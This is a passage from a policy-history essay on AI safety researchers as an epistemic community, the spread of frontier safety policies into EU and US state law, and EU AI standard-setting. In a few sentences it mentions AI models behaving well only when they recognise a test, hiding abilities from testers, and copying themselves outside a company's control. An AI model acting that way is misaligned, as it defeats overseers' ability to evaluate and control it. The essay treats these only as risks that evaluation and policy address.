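Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average, while safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something dangerous even in the worst case. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. If a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, a good result may mean either that the model is safe or that it is deceptive.

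Researchers therefore need some agreement about when a safety claim is good enough to rely on, and Navaie doubts that they have it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. He calculates that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28%.

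In July 2026 he proposed a code of eight principles for the field, including independent verification and explicit accounting for uncertainty. The code has four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can have a claim checked without publishing dangerous or commercially secret details. Following it would make the evidence about a model's safety easier for others to inspect and dispute, but would not certify that the model was safe.

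A lack of replication doesn't by itself mean the field fails Haas's third criterion, which requires members to share tests of validity but doesn't require those tests to be strict. But the argument over research on scheming suggests that members disagree even about the tests they use now. They largely agree that developers should evaluate models for dangerous behaviour, though they agree much less about what an evaluation proves.

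### A common policy aim

There is better evidence of agreement about policy. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them (55.4%) responded, including company staff, academics and members of civil society. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices listed. Agreement reached 98% for assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on unsafe use, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

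Support was weaker for some measures that would slow companies down or expose them to rivals. On a scale from −2 to 2, average support was 0.4 for notifying other laboratories, 0.6 for avoiding sudden jumps in capability, and 0.7 for letting laboratories scrutinise one another. Across the whole list, company staff were the most supportive group, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 for academics, which suggests they did not find the practices very threatening.

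The survey's design made agreement likely. Schuett and colleagues picked participants for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and considered whether they were available and willing to take part. Many of the practices in the survey were already in use at companies or had been proposed by specialists. The result shows what a selected group supported in the spring of 2023, before most of today's rules existed.

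The survey was part of a policy enterprise in Haas's sense. Its designers, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, hoped to help best practices emerge. They described a path in which companies try out practices, some become best practice, standards bodies adopt these, and legislators turn the standards into law. But they asked respondents what companies should do and not why, and two people can support the same audit while disagreeing about what it will find.

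### Experts with other causal beliefs

Researchers on discrimination and other present harms, often called the AI ethics community, explain harm differently. They argue that AI systems reproduce inequalities in the data and institutions around them, so making a model reliably follow instructions helps little if the instructions are unjust. They want affected people to take part in design and be able to challenge automated decisions. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, called the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued for studying AI systems together with the society that uses them. Ahmed sympathizes with this group. She told Hendrix that policymakers lose time on speculative risks when they could be testing solutions to existing problems.

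AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one group, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. But they classified 51% of researchers with at least two papers as mixed, and judged by that figure the gap looks much narrower. The safety papers also included a good deal of work on ordinary reliability.

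AI safety and AI ethics research may nevertheless be converging in subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found the two literatures growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were coming to resemble ethics papers. Researchers in both fields now worry about opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Some of the similarity may be superficial, since many researchers now write with the same AI tools.

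Engineers who write safety standards often come from fields where people can define and count failures. In commercial aviation, for example, designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Their remedies include backup systems, audits and careful records. Navaie borrows from this engineering tradition but accepts that alignment researchers cannot set a similar target, because they have neither the accident statistics nor a settled list of ways an AI system can fail. An engineer from this tradition can support a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 without any opinion about whether AI will seek power.

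Security specialists usually expect harm to come from a human attacker who exploits a weakness, and a successful break-in is good evidence that the weakness exists. Both they and researchers who study loss of control value red teaming, but the loss-of-control researchers also worry that the model itself could cause harm.

Sceptics of extreme risk have less in common. Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist, put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% in 2023, while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. In Field's survey, one respondent thought that current methods would never lead to general intelligence, and another was more afraid of companies using AI unethically. Both respondents doubted extreme risk, but they would probably recommend different rules.

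### Chinese and Western scientists

An epistemic community can cross borders, as the arms controllers' ideas did when they reached the Soviet Union. Some senior Chinese and Western scientists have taken a common position on AI. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected safety papers from roughly 35 organisations, and the only Chinese ones were two Tsinghua groups. They drew up their list from earlier surveys, which may have missed work in Chinese.

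These ties show that a few well-placed people share values and probably some causal beliefs, but not that Chinese and Western researchers trust the same tests or that many of their colleagues agree with them. UCLA DataX reports that when Ahmed asks people in China whether they feel they are in an AI arms race with the United States, they often say no and talk about jobs and regulation at home. Western company leaders, by contrast, often argue that they must build powerful AI before someone less responsible does. Researchers who disagree about whether there is a race could also disagree about what would make developers safer. For now, AI safety researchers seem more like an international group of scientists than an international epistemic community.

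### A small community within a coalition

AI safety as a whole is too varied to be a single epistemic community. *A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations across 17 research directions, from the mathematical foundations of agents to rules on disclosure, and also includes the growth of AI capabilities. The field is not quite a set of separate communities either, because many people work on more than one kind of problem.

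Researchers who study loss of control come closest to Haas's definition. They share a value and, broadly, a policy aim, and most seem to doubt that people could reliably correct a powerful AI system once it went wrong. They fit the definition least well in lacking settled tests of evidence. Security specialists, engineers, company staff and some ethics researchers form a looser coalition around them, supporting many of the same practices for their own reasons.

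This makes it harder to trace a standard back to the people who inspired it. Almost everyone in the coalition wants developers to test models before release, so a company that adopts this practice could have listened to any of them, or to none. A rule requiring developers to check whether a model hides its abilities from testers would be better evidence of influence by researchers who study loss of control, because few other people had a reason to ask for it.

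## How did frontier safety policies spread from one company into law?

Frontier safety policies are easier to trace than most safety practices, because the earliest ones credit the people who helped shape them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, the EU had a code of practice built around such documents, and California and New York had laws that require them. The policies' capability thresholds, tests and promised safeguards spread widely, but the promise to stop work if the safeguards are not ready spread less widely. The EU code includes a looser version of that promise, the two state laws omit it, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026.

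### METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy

The general idea came from METR, then a project called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good policy should contain. The developer should state which test results would mean it is unsafe to build more capable models with its current protections. It should describe those protections and the tests that should give early warning. It should also commit to a response, including a pause, if a model passes a limit before better protections are ready, and let outsiders check whether it is following the policy.

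In one of METR's examples, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help. It would also have to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, because a thief could get around the restrictions. If the developer could not control what users did, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to stop developing models with such capabilities until it could.

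METR wanted the idea to appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities soon can hope the limits will halt development in time, while someone who thinks the worry is premature can expect the developer to run some tests and carry on. A company could therefore adopt such a policy without accepting safety researchers' causal beliefs. This probably helped the idea spread, but it also makes adoption poor evidence that anyone was persuaded.

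METR influenced Anthropic's policy through contact that predated METR's post, as both organisations acknowledged. Anthropic cannot have copied the post, because the policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to its version history, and the post came out a week later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company's commitments are in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic's announcement also thanked ARC Evals for its expertise, particularly on testing whether a model can act autonomously. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Acknowledgements like these are much better evidence of influence than similar wording, although a company may also want to publicise advice from independent experts.

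Christiano, who helped design the framework, also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024. The company's board had to consult the Trust before changing Anthropic's version of the framework.

Anthropic borrowed the structure of its policy from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. The company placed its models at the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic promised not to release an ASL-3 model if expert testers found it posed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It left ASL-4 and above undefined, and promised to write the ASL-4 measures before its models reached ASL-3.

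This first policy was stricter than METR's proposal in one respect. METR had suggested a clause that would let a cautious developer continue if rivals were rushing ahead, provided it openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that Anthropic's original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

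### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Karnofsky compared both with Anthropic's policy and called the element all three share an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place.

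| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A model reaches a new AI Safety Level | A model scores "high" or "critical" in one of four risk categories | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| **Safeguards** | A set for each defined level | Enough to bring the score down to "medium" before release | The company chooses them case by case |
| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause training or release | No release above "medium", and no further development above "high" | Pause, or add measures such as better early-warning tests |

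Google DeepMind adopted the thresholds and the tests but did not commit to specific safeguards for each threshold, though it intended to do so in a later version. Outsiders can therefore see when the company ought to act, but have little to judge its actions against. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote that they intended to have outsiders audit some of their work.

Both companies may have been imitating Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) later credited its own policy with encouraging them, and wrote that they had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Both may also have been responding to Karnofsky, who had been privately urging companies to adopt such policies and who thanks people at all three developers for discussions in his essay. Or they may have been responding to governments. METR's post already mentioned a speech by the British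 technology secretary and a press release from a California state senator that discussed responsible scaling. The public documents do not separate these influences.

### Holden Karnofsky's roles

Karnofsky has held several roles in this history. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2023 he worked with METR on the original idea. In April 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, which published his essay that September. He began advising Anthropic on its policy around the same time, joined the company full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite that removed the pause.

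Karnofsky had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI well before he worked at Anthropic, through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he gave the marriage as one reason for leaving Open Philanthropy, where people could be unsure about his part in funding decisions. When a reader asked whether the conflict was more worrying in someone who would influence national policy, he answered that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He added that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights.

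Karnofsky argued in his defence that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of those shares, if it affected them at all. This is convincing for a pause in AI development, which he said he would choose if the decision were his alone. It is less convincing for a standard that Anthropic already met and its competitors did not, since such a rule could cost the competitors more. He asked readers to judge his arguments on their merits and decide how much weight to give his conflict of interest.

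### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments kept most of the structure of the earlier policies. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, monitor how close its models were to them, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. The companies also accepted a form of the pause, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risk enough.

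Companies could choose their own thresholds, but they were asked to justify them and to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. The text specified no capabilities or tests, and no regulator could enforce it. The looser wording may have made it easier for a varied group to sign, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, which were known for releasing model weights publicly. Once weights are public, a developer cannot reliably keep its safeguards in place.

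Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic did, most of them after Seoul. These later adopters had made a public promise to governments and had a deadline. So even if expert advice explains the first policy, political pressure may explain most of the others. Experts could still have affected the content of the later policies. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, so a choice that Christiano and ARC Evals influenced in 2023 could have reached companies that never spoke to them.

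### How experts and companies drafted the EU code

The EU's AI Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, which may be more burdensome, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. This requirement gives the code more force than the Seoul commitments, though the code is neither a statute nor a harmonised standard, which a formal committee would have to write.

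On 30 July 2024, the European Commission's AI Office invited organisations to take part, and it approved nearly four hundred. It divided the work among four groups and, according to the Commission, chose their chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission (2024) introduced them as independent experts on 30 September. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk, and Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright.

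Several vice-chairs worked on related questions. Marta Ziosi later interviewed standards experts with Huw Roberts. Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, helped run the 2023 survey of best practices, and two years later he was helping to turn such practices into a code with legal effect. His work on the survey could have influenced the code's text, but he was one of many people working on it.

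The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists industry best practice and the experience of model providers among its sources. The final version, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter must write a framework, define levels of risk partly by what its models can do, evaluate the models and apply safeguards. It may continue only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This partly preserves the promise to pause, but the company still sets most of the criteria for when it must stop. The code also contains duties that voluntary policies lacked, such as reporting serious incidents to the AI Office.

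Campaigners have accused the Commission of giving the companies too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation with the German group LobbyControl, used interviews with participants and leaked lobbying papers. The AI Office held workshops where model providers met the chairs, and nearly half of the organisations reported to have been invited were American companies. The roughly 350 other participants could not attend, and sources told the campaigners they never received the promised minutes. In the ordinary meetings, these other participants submitted questions in advance and could respond only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that just minor changes were still possible.

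The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, had helped introduce a Microsoft AI product in French companies, and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Their summaries could affect which comments the drafters noticed, but this is a smaller role than writing the code.

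The AI Office and the Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before publication. The Commission had already explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that providers could discuss the code's content in workshops as well as in the working groups because they are the main parties to whom it applies. That is a reasonable case for hearing from them separately, but it does not explain why the other participants had to wait so long for a workshop or why they did not get the minutes. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

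The best evidence that lobbying mattered is a change in how the code treated discrimination. The second draft would have required companies to assess large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The matching text shows that the two companies coordinated. It is less certain that their request caused the change, because the frontier safety policies that served as models for the code had never covered discrimination. Those policies dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, which are also the risks that most concern safety researchers. The change fit both the companies' interests and the researchers' priorities, but it was a loss for people who worry about present harms.

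### California and New York

California's legislature first tried a stricter law. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, citing various flaws (Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*). He then asked a group of experts for advice and released their report in 2025. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group (Governor of California, 2025).

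The advice came on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report favoured making companies disclose more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of incidents. Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel of Stanford, who both co-wrote it, were also vice-chairs for the EU code in the same months. If the two texts resemble each other, this overlap is one obvious way ideas could have passed between them.

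The California report also had links to the people behind the first policies. Karnofsky worked at Carnegie under Cuéllar from April 2024 until he left for Anthropic in January 2025. In his essay, he thanks Ian Klaus, a Carnegie colleague who became an author of the report, for support with drafting and publishing. These ties predate the report and may have carried ideas into it. But most of its 23 authors had no such connection to Karnofsky, among them Inioluwa Deborah Raji of Berkeley, who is known for research on auditing algorithms for bias.

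In January 2026, seven months after the report, Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar was joining its Long-Term Benefit Trust. His work as a trustee therefore cannot have influenced the report. He could have had a say in Anthropic's new policy, which took effect about five weeks after he joined. But Karnofsky had been pressing for that change for about a year by then, so Cuéllar is unlikely to have had much to do with its origin.

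SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators. Developers must also report serious incidents and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not set the thresholds or require anyone to stop developing or releasing a model. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

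The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature to replace the prohibition with publishing and reporting duties close to California's. In both states, the governor's intervention removed the provision most like a pause but left the duty to have a published framework.

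This is less than the framework's designers had expected. METR predicted in 2023 that outsiders would probably demand higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves, and Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that regulation should be stricter than self-regulation. But SB 53 closely matches his advice in one respect, since he had suggested that governments encourage companies to develop their own if-then commitments and thought it too early to prescribe particular ones. This does not show that legislators followed him, because a law that requires companies to do roughly what the largest of them already do is also easier to pass, particularly after a veto. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law.

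### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 drops this language. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do, but many of the stronger measures are now recommendations for the whole industry.

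According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards for future models, which the company could relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. One measure that moved into the recommendations is security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights.

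Anthropic gave three reasons. Its evaluations had not produced clear answers, so it could not use a crossed threshold to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And it could not meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. A RAND Corporation report had found that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

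Biological risk shows the difficulty with evaluations. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

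Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, put more weight on flaws in the design. He thought the old policy had done some good. For example, it had pushed many departments to cooperate in making the models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, which he doubted would have happened otherwise. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next level of capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. This gave the company a reason to decide that its models had not crossed the threshold, and he believed that this pressure was distorting its risk assessments.

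This partly fits what Haas expected of an expert whose causal beliefs run into contrary evidence. METR's proposal had assumed that evaluations could identify a point at which danger became clear, and Karnofsky now wrote that it had been a mistake to imagine a single such line. His revised advice also suited his employer, because it removed a promise that was about to become very expensive. Both explanations fit the timing, and both could be true. The same recommendation, based on the same evidence, would be more persuasive from an expert with no stake in Anthropic. Williams and Freund come close. They were rather negative at first, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause.

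Critics felt misled because many of them had taken the pause to be binding. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Karnofsky addressed this kind of criticism in the post itself. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise and the company was responsible for that.

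Anthropic did add some new obligations. It now publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. Outside experts must review a risk report only when a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a lot from the public version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These measures give outsiders more information about the risks Anthropic is taking but would not stop it from taking them.

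### Whether others followed

None of the laws had to change when Anthropic changed its policy. SB 53 lets a company revise its framework, and Anthropic now has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for meeting its legal duties. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary promises without changing its legal document. The laws had adopted the practice of publishing a plan, which Anthropic continued.

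The effect on other developers is harder to judge. Williams and Freund feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. But developers who face the same competition as Anthropic could also weaken their commitments without imitating it. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had revised its framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

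The idea of setting thresholds in advance has outlasted the promise to pause. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommended such thresholds for risks that could have widespread effects and be hard to reverse. It called for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to keep the option of shutting a system down. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei as well as European researchers. The report does not represent the contributors' official positions, so it is weak evidence of what those companies will do, but it shows that Chinese and Western experts can now recommend the same basic method in one document.

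### The coordination gap

Anthropic argued that it could not act alone, but frontier safety policies have lacked plans for joint action from the beginning. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that they focus on preventing harm and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. A policy may specify what its own company will do when a model crosses a threshold. It does not help a cloud provider or a rival developer decide what to do if, say, a model has copied itself outside the company's control but has not managed to improve itself.

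Mengesha considers this a problem of incentives. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for an emergency, but that company pays most of the cost, so each does less than would be best for all. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. He cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they do not know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Anthropic described much the same difficulty when it complained that ambiguous evaluations gave it a weak case for joint action.

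Existing policies refer to other companies' behaviour mostly to permit weaker safeguards when a competitor has none. Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. The authority running it would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could lose a deposit. Other fields have comparable arrangements. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency classifies nuclear incidents on a common scale.

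Nobody has tried such a register for AI, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies would resist it, since vague plans leave them more freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. He suggests that an independent technical panel choose the emergencies, with rotating members to limit the industry's influence. Finding members could be difficult, because many of the people who know these policies best have helped write them or have worked for the companies that did.

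## Who writes the formal AI standards?

A few companies developed the first frontier safety policies with help from a small number of outside experts. Formal standards are written by committees with hundreds of members. These committees work more slowly, and in the EU their standards can have legal effect. The EU's AI standards cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or running critical infrastructure. The most capable general-purpose models come under the code of practice instead.

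### From the Commission's request to legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act does the same. For example, it requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but does not define how much risk is acceptable or how much bias a system may have. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with questions such as whether a toy would catch fire. Two academics cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* say the AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights. According to Hennessy and Mügge, this creates a dilemma for the EU: it has strong reasons to delegate such detailed rules to private bodies, but equally strong reasons to keep control of them, because the details are political.

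The European Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to one or more European standards organisations. It sent its first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, which according to Kroet (2025) consist of 34 national standards bodies. The two organisations had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission left out a third organisation, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

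A company that wants to take part joins a national body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, and pays a membership fee. Each national body appoints experts to JTC 21 and has an AI committee that agrees on the country's position by consensus. The appointed experts draft the standards in five working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. Drafting often starts from scratch, with an open call for contributions.

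CEN and CENELEC then hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft through a national body. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote afterwards. EU law also lets four organisations take part in the process. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, and they receive EU money but have no vote.

The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They advise on the law but do not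 write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and with how they fitted together. The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content, so the people who draft it keep considerable discretion.

### How a company gains more than one voice

Countries vote on standards, but a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. It can then argue for the same position in several national committees and send several experts to JTC 21. One expert with long experience told Corporate Europe Observatory of meetings where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". Large companies also reportedly pay consultants to speak in countries where they have no office. Meeting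 participants hear only an expert's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare who pays them.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee has agreed on. The influence comes earlier, while the committee is deciding. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that companies solve a problem before it reaches the table.

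A company that already has an internal policy can also gain influence by submitting it when a working group calls for contributions. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. This need not involve bad faith, since the company may have the only detailed text available and other members may be glad of something to edit. Small firms and campaign groups seldom have an equivalent document, so they mostly respond to what others have written.

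Most of these claims come from a campaign group's interviews with just over ten people, several of them anonymous. But Roberts and Ziosi independently heard that big technology companies place experts in several national committees. Their interviewees included people who write standards and people in government and industry who use them. The companies probably do this, but neither set of interviews can show how often it changes a standard.

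### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The outcome of one dispute is known. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems, already existed when JTC 21 needed a quality management standard. American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use it, according to an expert who worked on both the international and European committees. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management item, a clear case of cross-membership.

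The objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the international definition would have let a company balance people's rights against its own profits. The Commission also judged the standard unsuitable. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected the companies of wanting delay, but offered no direct evidence.

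CEN and CENELEC published the replacement, EN 18286, in 2026. A representative of small businesses led its working group, and the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). So the large companies did not get the text they reportedly wanted, even though an editor came from one of them. But the Commission had a clear legal objection to that text, and the companies may do better on details that the Commission has no reason to contest.

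The expert also said that nobody had challenged the definition of risk in the international committee until JTC 21 compared it with the Act. A group of experts can agree on a definition for years simply because the people who would object to it are absent. The committee's members were used to managing risks to a business, and few outsiders were present to ask about risks to anyone else.

### Delays and a shorter procedure

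The standards were originally due in April 2025. In its second request, the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the rules for high-risk systems were then due to take effect. The JTC 21 secretariat attributed the delays to technical complexity, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who were new to drafting standards, in a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith described heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance.

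In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved two shortcuts, which they called exceptional and temporary. First, a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then make final comments. Second, if national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, it would skip the separate formal vote. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard.

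These shortcuts probably favour people who can afford to work on standards for much of the week, since they are the most likely to be "already active" and can raise their concerns while the text is still open. A charity or small company that first sees the draft at the public enquiry may comment too late to change the version that companies will use.

EN 18286 is the only standard to have completed the process so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company that follows EN 18286 must still show by other means that it meets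 the Act's other requirements, such as those on cybersecurity and data quality.

Standards on those subjects are still in preparation. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that CEN and CENELEC expect to deliver several of them only by April 2027. The EU has postponed the legal duties to give the two bodies time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. EN 18286 took about three months from publication to citation. If the others take as long, companies would have around five months to adapt before the first of those dates. The Commission is drafting guidelines in case the standards are late again.

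### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the people on JTC 21. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that it had identified 143 of them.

| Whom they represented | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
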